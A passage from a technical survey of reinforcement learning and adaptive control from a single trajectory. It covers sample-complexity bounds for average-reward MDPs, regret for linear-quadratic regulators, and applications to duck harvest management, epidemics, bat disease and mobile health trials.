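Lee and colleagues also analyse a policy-gradient method, SCPMA, which repeatedly evaluates its current policy and shifts probability towards better actions, while giving each action a probability of at least α. The number of steps grows as ε^(−4) if the shifts get larger each round at a rate that depends on a constant C, the largest ratio between how often two permitted policies visit the same state. Setting this rate requires knowing C. Shifts of constant size don't require it, but the number of steps then grows as ε^(−9).

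Even the better rate is optimistic, because α has to shrink with ε, which can make C grow. For the ducks, C is (1 − α)/α. At ε = 0.05, the theorem sets α to about 0.01, so C is about 100, and halving ε roughly doubles C. The bound contains C to the fourth power, so the number of steps it allows for the ducks grows much faster than ε^(−4).

### The benchmark with a generative model

To see how many extra samples these methods need because they have only a single stream, we can compare them with the best that any learner could do with a generative model. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (November 2026), Zurek and Chen determined this limit for learners that know the rewards and fix the number of samples in advance. The method draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP.

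If the learner solves it with a discount factor chosen using a known bound H on the bias span, the number of samples is of order SAH × log(SA/δ)/ε². Solving the undiscounted problem directly requires no prior knowledge and takes on the order of SAD × log(SA/δ)/ε² samples. Zurek and Chen also proved matching lower bounds, so no method of this kind can improve either result by more than a constant factor. The best earlier diameter-based lower bound for learners that choose their samples as they go has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ).

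The estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated probabilities, so the usual bounds for independent samples don't apply directly. Earlier proofs replaced one state at a time with an absorbing state of fixed value u, which made the other values independent of the samples from that state. They then had to cover a grid of possible values of u, and the size of the grid added logarithms of the horizon or of 1/ε. Zurek and Chen show that the error in the relevant Bellman equation always increases with u, so they only need to control it at two endpoints, one on each side of the estimated value.

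In the running example, SAH/ε² is 80,000 and SAD/ε² is 320,000. The theorems' constants make the required sample sizes much larger. With δ = 0.05, the diameter-based theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 only after 13.5 billion samples. SAH/ε² and SAD/ε² are therefore useful for comparing methods but not for planning how long to collect data.

### Learning which samples to collect

*Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, by Wang (October 2026), answers the question that Tuynman and colleagues left open. The extra factor of D in Online-DFE comes from requesting the same number of samples of every pair, even in states that the system rarely enters. Wang illustrates this with a two-state system that moves from the common state to the rare one with probability p, whatever the learner does, and always returns at the next step. If p is 0.01, a learner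 that requires half its samples to come from the rare state needs about 50 steps per sample, while one that accepts samples in the proportions in which they occur needs one.

The rare state needs fewer samples because no policy can spend much time there, so errors in its estimated probabilities have less effect on the gain. To measure how well a set of samples covers the state-action pairs that policies visit, Wang divides the share of time a policy spends on each pair by that pair's share of the samples, adds up these ratios, and takes the highest total over all policies. A lower total means better coverage. In the two-state example with two identical actions, the total is 4 for both allocations, although one takes about 50 times as many steps to collect as the other.

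The learner doesn't know in advance which proportions the system can supply, so it has to find out. Each attempt has three stages:

1. In a pilot phase, the learner counts its visits to each pair and treats 1/(visits + 1) as the reward for another visit. It plans optimistically to collect these artificial rewards, which makes it seek out neglected pairs. The visit counts, plus one for every pair, then set the proportions for the next stage.
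2. The learner chooses a total M, divides it among the pairs in these proportions, and collects that many new next states for each. The artificial reward is now 1 for any pair that still lacks samples and 0 for the others.
3. It computes a lower bound L on the gain of a candidate policy and an upper bound U on the optimal gain. If U − L is at most ε, it stops and returns the policy. Otherwise it discards its data and tries another pilot length or another M, while the system continues from wherever it is.

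The second stage doesn't take too many steps, because the pilot has already shown that the system can supply samples in roughly these proportions. Wang proves that for any record of t steps, however the learner chose its actions, some steady pattern of movement through the system would visit every pair at least as many times within about 1.25t steps. Getting into this pattern takes a number of extra steps roughly proportional to DS. Apart from logarithms, that number doesn't grow with t, so it matters less as the pilot gets longer.

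In the third stage, the learner uses discounted values to bound the optimal gain, which always lies between the lowest and highest optimal discounted values, each multiplied by 1 − γ. For the ducks, even with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities, these bounds are 0.41 and 0.59 when γ = 0.9, and 0.49 and 0.51 when γ = 0.99. The learner computes L from pessimistic predictions of the next state's value and U from optimistic ones. With more samples, these predictions get closer together and the learner can use a discount factor closer to 1.

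With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops with an ε-optimal policy within

start-up + SA(H + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε

steps, up to constants and logarithms. This includes all travel and all failed attempts, and the learner needs to know neither H nor D. The last term allows for the time a policy may take to settle into its long-run pattern. The start-up cost is D times the sum, over all pairs, of either the number of possible next states or D, whichever is smaller.

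For the running example, the expressions compare as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Access | Start-up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-DFE | Single stream | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |
| Earlier generative-model method with a sample collector | Single stream | 36,000 | 1.9 million |
| Wang | Single stream | At most 8,000 | 96,000 + 16,000 |
| Zurek and Chen, diameter | Generative model | None | 320,000 |
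| Zurek and Chen, known span | Generative model | None | 80,000 |

Wang derived the bound in the second row by combining the sample-collection algorithm in Online-DFE with an earlier generative-model method that doesn't require knowing the span. Wang's total is below the generative-model figure for the diameter because the span here is only a quarter of the diameter. The last row is the closest comparison, and relative to it the single stream adds about 40%.

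### When travel adds nothing to the worst case

The paper's main result compares learning from a single stream with learning from a generative model over whole classes of systems. For the class of communicating systems with at most S states, at most A actions and a diameter of at most D, both learners need on the order of SAD/ε² steps in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

Wang proves this for S ≥ 12, A ≥ 3, ε ≤ 1/32, δ ≤ 1/16 and D ≥ 32, with a larger minimum D if there are very many states. The start-up term must also be small enough, which it always is if every action has at most two possible next states. Without such a limit, it is small enough if ε² times the smaller of S and D is at most 1. At ε = 1/32, this allows up to 1,024 states. The question is still open for less accurate policies in larger systems. The running example has too few states, too small a diameter and too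 large an ε for this comparison, but the upper bound still applies to it.

The diameter D matters even when the learner can request samples from any state, because slow systems are hard to learn about. Wang's hardest examples resemble those of Jaksch and colleagues for regret, with one slightly better action hidden among many in a system that rarely changes state. With D = 80 and ε = 1/32, this action lowers the chance of leaving the good state from 0.1 to 0.075. Most samples show no change of state, so each candidate action needs on the order of D/ε² samples. A single-stream learner can stay within the same order even counting the steps it spends moving between states.

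This statement concerns worst cases, so a generative model can still be far better on a particular system. In the example where the learner has to find a sequence of actions, a generative model reduces more than 40 billion steps to an expression that evaluates to 640,000. This is consistent with the worst-case statement because any class that includes this system must allow a diameter of about 3 × 10^11, which makes the worst case in that class far harder for both learners.

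The result also assumes that the learner knows the reward of every pair in advance. This suits an agency that knows the harvest from each population and season but not how the population will respond. Tuynman and colleagues make the same assumption and argue that rewards are often easier to estimate than transition probabilities. The communicating assumption is more restrictive because it excludes the dam and any system with transient states.

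The method also doesn't use the rewards to decide what to sample. In the duck example, it aims to take a quarter of its samples from each state-action pair, so about a quarter would come from closed seasons with a high population, which can't affect the certificate. MDP-NaS takes the rewards into account, but its rate holds only as δ goes to zero.

The theorem's constants are too large for practical use. The proof multiplies the 96,000 in the running example by about a billion and by a further confidence factor in the thousands, so the guaranteed upper bound on the stopping time exceeds 10^17 steps. The stopping rule uses the observed data, so the learner may stop much earlier. In a simulation, Wang tested the lower bound L on cycles of states with a bias span of 1, using data from uniformly random actions. Making movement around the cycle 256 times slower changed the gap between L and the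 optimal gain by no more than about 2%, consistent with the theory that this error depends on the span and not on travel time. The simulation did not include the pilot, the steered collection or the stopping rule.

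## Linear systems with quadratic costs

The regret and certification bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the state is a measured quantity that never takes the same value twice. Among continuous systems, researchers understand linear ones best. A learner can estimate a linear system without revisiting any state, because an observation from any state carries information about the same few coefficients.

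Suppose the duck agency runs a pump to keep its marsh near an ideal water level. Let x_t be the deviation from that level on day t, in centimetres, and u_t the amount of water the agency pumps in (or out, if negative). The level follows

x_(t+1) = a × x_t + b × u_t + w_t,

where a is the share of a deviation that persists until the next day and b is the effect of one unit of pumping. The weather adds w_t, which is independent from day to day, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each day costs x_t² + u_t². The agency knows this cost formula but not a and b, which both happen to be 1.

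This is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). In the general version, which Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, describe, the state and input are vectors, matrices A and B replace a and b, and the cost is a quadratic function of state and input. For a learner who knows A and B, the best policy is linear feedback, u = Kx. In the marsh, the gain K comes from the Riccati equation:

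P = 1 + a²P/(1 + b²P), K = −abP/(1 + b²P).

With a = b = 1, P is 1.618 and K is −0.618. The agency should pump out 0.618 units for every centimetre of excess water, which leaves 0.382 of the deviation for the next day. The long-run cost is P times the noise variance, or 1.618 a day. Cancelling the whole deviation every day would cost 2 a day, and without any pumping the level would drift further and further from the ideal.

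Starting at deviation x instead of the ideal level adds Px² to the total future cost. Since x has no upper limit, the bias span and the diameter are both infinite, so bounds based on either don't apply.

### Least squares on one trajectory

Suppose first that the pump is off, so the agency only has to estimate a. Least squares picks the value that best predicts each day's level from the previous one. Its error is

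(sum of x_t × w_t)/(sum of x_t²).

Although the levels are correlated, the terms in the numerator are uncorrelated because each day's weather is independent of everything before it. With noise variance 1, the error is therefore typically about 1/√(sum of x_t²), so larger deviations make the estimate more accurate.

Slow mixing makes deviations larger, which makes a easier to estimate. If a is 0.9, shocks fade slowly and x_t² averages 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3. After 1,000 days, the standard error of the estimate of a is about 0.014, compared with 0.032 if a is 0. For estimating the average level, however, the same correlation cuts the effective sample size by the factor of 19 found earlier.

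In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved that the error is of order √((1 − |a|)/T) when |a| is clearly below 1, 1/T when |a| is about 1, and |a|^(−T) when |a| is larger. When |a| is 1 or more, the system never mixes, so an argument based on nearly independent blocks would give no bound. Simchowitz and colleagues instead showed that the noise within any block of days makes the state reasonably large with a fixed probability, whatever happened earlier. Their theorem for vector states covers every system that does not grow exponentially.

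Later work found similar behaviour in systems whose next state depends on the last p states. With a sharper analysis than the naive one, *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) avoids multiplying the squared error by p or by a factor that measures slow mixing, whichever is larger.

Sampling a continuous-time linear system more often can't replace observing it for longer. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) proves that no estimator can guarantee an error below order 1/√T from a run of length T, however often it samples.

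### What good feedback hides

With the pump on, the agency has to estimate b as well. But if it always follows u = −0.618x, its record only shows

x_(t+1) = (a − 0.618b) × x_t + w_t,

so it can learn the combination a − 0.618b and nothing else. The true values give 0.382, but so do a = 0.691 and b = 0.5. In that second system the best gain is −0.382, with a cost of 1.528 a day. An agency that lived in the second system but believed in the first would lose 0.09 a day forever, and its record would match its predictions perfectly, as with the nest boxes.

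The remedy is to add a random amount η_t to the pumping. The effect of η_t on the next day's level reveals b, which together with the combination gives a.

### Where the square root comes from

How much noise should the agency add? Suppose η_t has variance t^(−1/2).

- **Cost of the noise.** One unit of variance costs 1 + b²P = 2.618, partly for the pumping itself and partly for the disturbance it causes later. The variances add up to about 2√T over T days, so the total cost is about 5.2√T.
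- **Cost of remaining errors.** By day t the agency has collected information of about 2√t on b, so its squared error is about 1/(2√t). Near the true values, the resulting error in K costs about 0.17 times that squared error per day. This adds up to about 0.17√T.

Over 10,000 days, the noise adds 524 and the errors add 17 to an unavoidable cost of 16,180. The agency could reduce the combined addition from 541 to about 189 by multiplying the noise variance by 0.18, but it would have to know a and b to find that factor.

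If the noise has variance t^(−p), it adds about T^(1−p) to the total cost and the errors add about T^p, so the total grows most slowly when p = 1/2.

This calculation depends on the extra cost being quadratic in the error. Since K = −0.618 minimises the cost, small departures from it add little. A gain of −0.5 adds 0.049 a day, and a gain of −0.56, about half as far off, adds 0.011. Mania and colleagues proved the quadratic relation for general systems when the errors in A and B are small enough. An earlier controller, designed to tolerate model errors, had a guarantee only linear in the error, which led to noise of variance t^(−1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3). However, its guarantee holds for larger errors, so it may be the better choice early on.

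### Matching bounds

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this rate when both matrices are unknown. In the marsh example, suppose two systems have values of b that differ by d but look identical under the optimal feedback. To tell them apart, the agency must depart from that feedback by amounts whose squares add up to about 1/d², which adds a similar amount to the total cost. If it doesn't tell them apart, it incurs an extra cost of about d²T in one of the two systems. When d² = 1/√T, both extra costs are of order √T.

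For n state variables and m inputs, the best possible regret is of order

√(m² × n × T),

up to logarithms. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by a factor of only 1.41. Feedback alone reveals n² combinations of the unknown coefficients, and learning these costs only about n² log T. The other nm combinations require noise in every input.

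A simple method achieves this rate by re-estimating the system at intervals of doubling length, applying the feedback rule that would be optimal if the estimate were correct, and adding random noise to the actions. Random noise is enough because the same linear dynamics hold in every state, so the learner doesn't need to reach a remote state, like position 20 in the earlier chain, to learn how actions work there.

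The bounds match only in their dependence on T, n and m. The upper bound also grows as the size of P to the power 5.5, while the lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of that size. P is large for a system that is hard to control, so the two bounds can then be far apart.

### When regret is logarithmic

If the agency knows from the pump's manual that b is 1, it can calculate a from the combination a − 0.618b, which it can estimate under feedback. The squared error then falls as 1/t without any added noise. The excess cost per day also falls as 1/t, so the total is about 1.8 ln T, or 17 over 10,000 days.

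Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, proved expected regret of order log² T for a known B. They obtained the same rate for a known A, provided the optimal gain isn't close to zero in any input direction. If it is, a good controller barely uses that direction, so the data contain almost no evidence of its effect. They showed that regret of order √T is then unavoidable, even with one state variable and one input.

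Regret depends on whether systems that look the same under the optimal feedback have different optimal gains. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives the rates for systems close to a known model, at distances that shrink as T^(−1/4). Regret grows as √T if some small change in the system alters the optimal gain but can't be detected under the optimal feedback. Otherwise it grows as log T, or stays bounded if the optimal gain doesn't vary to first order with any of the unknown parameters.

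The cost formula can determine which case applies. In the marsh, hidden changes alter the best gain, so the rate is √T. But if pumping were free, the agency would cancel the whole deviation every day with K = −a/b = −1. This rule can't distinguish between systems with a = b, but −1 is the best gain for all of them. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) proves expected regret of order log² T for such cases, including systems where only some inputs are free. Its algorithm adds noise only during a short initial phase.

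These logarithmic rates hold only on average. Vignola and colleagues point out that the total cost fluctuates on the order of √T even under the optimal controller. For the marsh, the standard deviation of the total cost over 10,000 days is about 265, so an agency with a single marsh could not detect an expected regret of 17 from its total cost.

### Stability before learning

Most of these results assume that the learner starts with a stabilising controller, one that keeps the state from growing without limit. In the marsh, any gain between −2 and 0 stabilises the system. Like the communicating assumption in finite systems, such a controller ensures that the learner can bring the state back after any experiment.

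Cassel and colleagues also use the initial controller as a fallback. A bad estimate can destabilise the system and lead to exponentially large costs, and even a small chance of this could dominate the expected regret. Their algorithm therefore switches back to the initial controller permanently if the state or the estimated gain becomes too large.

Without such a controller, the learner has to find one while the state grows. This is manageable with one state variable, since fast growth also makes estimation easy. With many variables, the quadratic cost can become very large, because estimating a general system takes about as many observations as there are state variables. With 50 variables, a deviation that grows by half at each step would be about 640 million times as large after the 50 steps needed for estimation.

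*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows that part of this cost is unavoidable. For every algorithm without prior knowledge, there is a system on which its cost is exponential in the number of state variables with high probability, even without noise. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that accurate estimation may not be enough, because finding a stabilising controller for some easily identified systems still takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension.

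Many systems are easier than these worst cases. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) gives a method that probes the system with random inputs and finds a stabilising controller in finite time with high probability. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, estimate only the part of the system that grows. Under their assumptions, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the number of unstable directions, which may be 2 or 3 in a system with 50 state variables. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) treats the same task with random noise.

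Other prior knowledge can replace the initial stabilising controller. In *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, Fisher and Annaswamy (2025) adjust the controller at every step so that the system behaves like a known stable one, and only then move towards the estimated optimum. With high probability, their regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the inputs can directly cancel everything unknown about the dynamics, and that the learner knows bounds on the unknown coefficients. For the marsh, this means knowing whether the pump raises or lowers the water and roughly how strongly. In simulations, their method had much lower regret than existing ones when no stabilising controller was available at the start.

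### Partly observed systems

So far the learner has observed the whole state. Now suppose the marsh has two basins, with a gauge only in the upper one. The upper basin's level z varies randomly from day to day. The agency controls only the lower basin, whose next level is θz + u plus noise. The cost depends on both levels, but the agency observes neither the lower level nor the cost.

The best input is −θ/4 times the gauge reading, so the agency needs to know θ. Neither θ nor the pumping affects the gauge, so any given record has the same probability whatever the value of θ. No experiment can therefore reveal θ, and regret grows in proportion to time.

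*Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) classifies how worst-case regret can grow with the number of time steps T for a known, bounded family of partly observed linear systems. The regret is bounded, logarithmic, a power of T with exponent below 1, or linear. The rate depends on how fast the evidence distinguishing two systems vanishes as their optimal controllers become more alike. One family in the paper has regret of order T^(1/3). If the cost depends only on the measured outputs and the inputs, the exponent never exceeds 1/2, and linear regret can't occur.

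Liu also gives a finite procedure that determines the rate before the learner collects any data. The learner doesn't need a controller that stabilises every candidate system, and finding a suitable controller adds at most a logarithmic term. This term's constants depend on the family, so the result is consistent with the exponential costs in high dimensions.

### Nonlinear systems

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) replaces the linear law with a nonlinear model that has d unknown parameters, such as a neural network of fixed size. The goal is to make the output follow a reference signal, without penalizing the inputs. At each step, the learner fits the parameters to all the data so far by least squares, then picks the input that makes the predicted next output equal the reference.

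The average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, the lowest possible value, even if the parameter estimates never converge. As in the marsh with free pumping, the learner only has to predict well along the path it takes, so it needs no added noise.

The assumptions are strong. The parameters lie in a known bounded set, and the candidate models' predictions differ by at most a constant multiple of the size of recent outputs and inputs. A suitable input must always exist, and keeping the outputs moderate must also keep the inputs moderate.

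Convergence can also be very slow. With Gaussian noise and predictions that vary smoothly enough with the parameters, the average squared prediction error falls as T^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithms. Halving it takes about 64 times as much data with ten parameters and 2^51 times as much with a hundred. Li proves that this rate is the best possible for the method in general, although particular models may do better. If the model's relative error δ is small enough, the system remains stable, but the guarantee includes an error of order δ^(4/(d+2)) that more data can't remove. With ten parameters and δ = 0.001, δ^(4/(d+2)) is 0.1.

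The bounded parameter set is essential because a flexible model can fit the past perfectly and still fail at the next step. In one of the paper's examples, the candidate models differ only near one output level, which the parameter θ determines. The learner can always choose a θ that places this level at the current output, where it has no data yet. The chosen model fits every past observation exactly, but the resulting input doubles the output. This repeats at each step, so the output grows as 2^t even without noise.

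## Applications to epidemics, waterfowl and personal health

The constants in the theorems above are far too large for the bounds to be useful with thirty years of duck counts or a few weeks of epidemic data. Researchers therefore choose a model with few parameters and test their methods on simulated data. Hu and colleagues did this for influenza and mallards.

### Influenza on a simulated network

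In the influenza model, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and meets others at home, at school or work, and in public places. The model's 17 unknown parameters govern how often sick people stay at home, how likely contacts are, and how age, susceptibility and treatment affect transmission. An outbreak starts with 10% of people infected, and the health department can treat at most 20% of the population each day.

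Hu and colleagues compared their version of Thompson sampling with no treatment and with a short-sighted rule that treats the people most likely to become infected by the next day. The table gives the share of people infected in a population of 1,000 whose contacts form a Barabási–Albert network, in which a few people have very many contacts.

| Rule | Infected after 10 days | Infected after 20 days |
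|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 45.2% | 36.4% |
| Short-sighted | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 19.9% | 11.3% |

The department observes only one epidemic, but it can learn quickly because the same parameters apply to everyone. Each day, hundreds of susceptible people either catch the disease or don't, and every outcome is evidence about those parameters.

The results don't show how much exploration contributed. Thompson sampling chose treatments for their effect over many days, while the short-sighted rule looked only one day ahead. The comparison didn't include a greedy planner, which would look as far ahead as Thompson sampling but always use the best current estimate. The simulated treatment is also very strong. For two 40-year-olds of average susceptibility, one of them infected, treating either cuts the daily chance of transmission from about 23% to 1%.

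The evidence on this type of network only weakly supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the advantage of Thompson sampling grows with the population. After ten days, Thompson sampling led the short-sighted rule by 9.7 percentage points with 100 people and by 11.2 with both 1,000 and 100,000.

### Mallards in simulation

In the mallard model, the agency chooses a liberal, moderate, restricted or closed hunting season each year. Reproduction rises with the number of ponds and falls with the number of birds. Hu and colleagues simulated the population from 1995 to 2016 under the seasons the government actually chose, then used each method to manage it for fifteen more years.

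With 10 million birds in 1995, the average fifteen-year harvest was 14.54 (presumably in millions of birds) under Thompson sampling and 14.42 under approximate dynamic programming, the standard method in this field. A permanently liberal season, which uses no data, reached 14.41. A permanently moderate season reached 13.24 and a permanently restricted one 8.79.

This test provides little evidence about learning, since Thompson sampling beat a fixed rule by less than 1%. The only unknowns are the two pond coefficients, which the agency learns equally well under any policy. By 2016 it has only 21 year-to-year changes to estimate them from, so the standard error is about 0.2 on a coefficient whose true value is 0.34. Such a large error does little harm if a liberal season is nearly always the best choice.

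The results of both simulations are averages over 1,000 runs. A real agency gets only one run, so it could not tell whether its method had raised or lowered its results by 1%.

### The American waterfowl programme

The simulation assumes the effect of hunting on survival is known, but in the real programme this is one of the main uncertainties. According to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management*, the government adopted the adaptive approach for ducks in 1995. Each year, aerial surveys and hunter questionnaires provide data on population, habitat and harvest. The Service then develops proposals with the states and the flyway councils, which represent the regions along the main migration routes. After public review, it announces limits within which each state sets its own season.

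The programme uses four basic models of the mallard population. Jim Nichols explains in the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11* that they combine different hypotheses about births and deaths. Under the additive hypothesis, every bird that hunters shoot is an extra death. Under the compensatory hypothesis, hunting partly replaces other deaths, so moderate hunting reduces the population less. The models also differ in how strongly reproduction falls as the population grows.

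Each model has a weight, which is its probability given the record so far. When a new count arrives, scientists multiply each weight by the probability that the model gave to that count, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose there were only two models, with equal weights, and the additive one predicted 7.0 million mallards and the compensatory one 7.6 million, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 million. A count of 7.1 million would change the weights to 0.55 for the additive model and 0.45 for the compensatory one.

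If the predictions differed by 0.6 million every year, it would take about ten years for the odds to reach 19 to 1 in favor of the true model. If they differed by 0.3 million, it would take about 42 years. The difference depends partly on the hunting season the Service sets, because the two hypotheses disagree about the effect of hunting. The Service calculates the best season from the models and their current weights, without considering how much could be learned from each season. The greedy learner with the nest boxes ignored the value of learning in the same way.

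The newest report in the annual series covers the 2027 hunting season, according to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Scott Boomer* page, a profile of the programme's working group coordinator. The 2026 survey estimated 33.4 million breeding ducks, close to the 33.9 million of 2025, but the mallard estimate was the lowest in 33 years (Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026)). Even so, Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons in all flyways again for 2027–28, because the models still indicate that current harvests are sustainable.

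The scientists in that outlook attribute yearly changes in duck numbers far more to water on the prairies than to hunting at current levels. If they are right, the agency is trying to detect a small effect in a record that mostly reflects the weather. A long run of liberal seasons makes this harder, because it gives little evidence of how a restricted season would affect duck numbers.

The weights also reflect only how well the models perform relative to one another, so adjusting them can't correct an error that all four share. In 2002, the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service extensively revised the mallard models themselves because earlier estimates of survival and reproduction appeared to be too high.

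Climate change may violate the assumption that the transition law stays fixed. Runge and Ashander (2023) studied mallard management when survival and reproduction drift away from their historical averages. They developed methods for finding policies that change over time, along with several projections of duck habitat on the Canadian prairies. An agency that uses such a policy relies on a forecast of how the law will change, which it can't make from its past counts alone.

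### White-nose syndrome in bats

White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats first recorded in New York State in 2006, has killed more than 5.7 million bats. Laber, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal treatment allocations in space and time for on-line control*, developed a method for choosing which American counties to treat once a treatment is available. Their data came from a single epidemic, observed in more than 1,100 counties with caves.

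Their spatial model gives the probability that an infected county infects a healthy one within a year. The log odds are

county effects − treatment effects − c × distance/(caves in one county × caves in the other)^0.22,

where c is a positive constant. The county effects depend on the number of caves, cold days, area and number of bat species. Caves play the role of mass in a law of gravity, so two distant counties with many caves can be as closely linked as two neighbours with few.

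Laber and colleagues fitted the model to the spread from 2006 to 2014. No county was treated in those years, so they had to assume a treatment effect. They chose one that would reduce the spread by 95% if every county were treated every year. In the model, treating either of two counties divides the odds of transmission between them by about six.

The method can treat at most 67 infected and 67 healthy counties a year, about 12% of the total. It gives each county a priority score, a weighted sum of three features. For a healthy county, these are its risk of infection, the effect of treating it on other counties, and its risk multiplied by a measure of how central it is. For an infected county, the features are similar but based on the counties it could infect. The method selects the highest-scoring counties in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, because treating one county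 lowers the need to treat its neighbours. Every year, it draws new model parameters by Thompson sampling and searches for the feature weights that work best in simulated epidemics.

Laber and colleagues compared this method, which they call policy search, with four alternatives. The proximal policy treats counties near the boundary between infected and healthy areas. The myopic policy treats the healthy counties most likely to become infected next, and the infected counties that threaten them most. The other two treat no county or every county. These are the averages over 100 simulated epidemics from 2015 to 2022:

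| Policy | Counties infected at the end |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 43% |
| Proximal | 39% |
| Myopic | 36% |
| Policy search | 22% |
| Treat every county | 17% |

Policy search achieved four-fifths of the reduction that came from treating everywhere, with about an eighth of the treatments, even though its first decision relied on a prior centred on four times the true treatment effect. The model draws each county's infection independently, given the current state of all counties, so even one year with 134 treated counties gives a lot of evidence about the treatment. In separate tests on artificial landscapes, policy search did better than the proximal and myopic policies when its model ignored every county characteristic except location.

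But the epidemic runs only once, and in the model an infected county never recovers. The system is therefore not communicating, and an early mistake that lets a county become infected can't be undone. In the published discussion of the paper by Laber and colleagues, Robin Henderson observed that an emerging epidemic gives only one chance to both learn and act. Dean Eckles and Maurits Kaptein expected a greedier version of the method to leave fewer counties infected, because there are only eight treatment periods in which to use what exploration reveals. The comparison doesn't show whether they were right, since neither the proximal nor the myopic policy plans ahead.

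Two other discussants, Seongho Kim and Weng Kee Wong, asked whether the spatial model could accommodate the pattern of spread seen by March 2018. The disease had reached Washington State, which had no infected regions nearby, while Florida had reported no cases despite being close to infected regions.

### Many people, each with one stream

A health app collects a separate stream of data from each user. HeartSteps, for example, encourages physical activity and decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) mentions its 90-day trial for people with stage-1 hypertension. Such a trial involves 450 decisions for each participant.

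This is little data for learning about one person. If the app sends a suggestion half the time and outcomes are uncorrelated, an estimate of the suggestion's effect from 450 decisions has a standard error of 0.09 standard deviations of the outcome. A true effect of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With data from 100 people who respond alike, the standard error falls to 0.009. Several trials have therefore used algorithms that pool data from all users to decide what to send to each one. Many of these algorithms also ignore delayed effects of treatment, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

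Pooling data across users provides some of the replication that a single stream lacks, but it also makes the users' records depend on one another. For example, if early users happen to respond well, the algorithm sends more suggestions to everyone.

### Why ordinary standard errors fail

Suppose 100 people use an app for two days. On the first day, the app sends a suggestion to half of them at random and estimates its effect. The true effect is 1 and the noise in each person's outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. On the second day, the app sends each person a suggestion with probability 0.5 plus the error in the estimate. For example, an estimate of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.6.

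An analyst then wants to know the average outcome on the second day under the policy the app would have used with a perfect estimate. The ordinary standard error treats the 100 outcomes as independent and is 0.11. But an error on the first day changes the probability of a suggestion for all 100 people, which shifts their average by the same amount as the error. The variances from the two sources add, so the true standard error is √(0.11² + 0.2²), or 0.23. A nominal 95% confidence interval based on the ordinary standard error would contain the right answer only about two-thirds of the time. Recruiting more people would not improve this coverage, because the ordinary and true standard errors shrink at the same rate.

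Zhang and colleagues correct this with what they call the adaptive sandwich variance. The ordinary sandwich estimator takes each person's contribution to the estimate, squares it and averages over people. (The name comes from the formula, which places this average between two copies of another matrix.) The adaptive version adds a second term to each person's contribution before squaring:

contribution to the final estimate + effect of this person's earlier data on the estimate through later policies.

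In the example, the second term reflects how much a person's first-day outcome changed the probability of a suggestion on the second day, and how much that change moved the average.

The correction is valid even if the algorithm's model of its users is wrong, but it requires every action to keep a minimum probability and the probabilities to vary smoothly with the algorithm's estimates. A rule that always picks the action with the higher estimate fails both conditions. The theory also assumes that the number of people grows while the number of decisions per person stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to an agency with a single duck population.

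### Online V-learning

The correction is unnecessary for some questions. In *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data*, Ganesaraman and Kosorok (2026) analyse an algorithm that updates its policy after each batch of decisions. It uses the pooled record to estimate the discounted value of every candidate policy, then applies the policy with the highest estimate to the same patients in the next batch.

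The average outcome in the two-day example depended on which policy the app used, but a candidate policy's discounted value is the same whichever policy produced the data. The algorithm estimates this value from the Bellman equation, reweighting each decision for the difference between the candidate policy and the policy in use. At the correct values, the weighted differences between the two sides of the equation average zero whichever policy is in use. An error in that policy therefore affects the precision of the estimates but doesn't shift them all in one direction, and ordinary standard errors remain valid. This argument requires that a weighted sum of known features can represent every candidate policy's value function exactly.

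Ganesaraman and Kosorok prove that the learned policy converges to the best candidate as either the number of patients or the number of batches grows while the other stays fixed. When the number of patients grows, they also provide valid confidence intervals for the policy's value. When the number of batches grows, the policy converges with probability 1, even with a single patient, but they give no convergence rate or confidence intervals.

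If the group of patients is fixed, the states they pass through must keep varying enough to identify the value functions. Both results also assume that all patients follow the same transition law, that this law never changes, and that one candidate policy is strictly best. If a person gradually stopped reacting to messages, their transition law would change, unless the state recorded how often they had received messages.

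In simulations with 25 to 250 patients, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 92% to 96% of runs. Results for the smallest case, with 25 patients and one batch, were less reliable than this suggests because the estimated standard error averaged 1.65, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 2.25.

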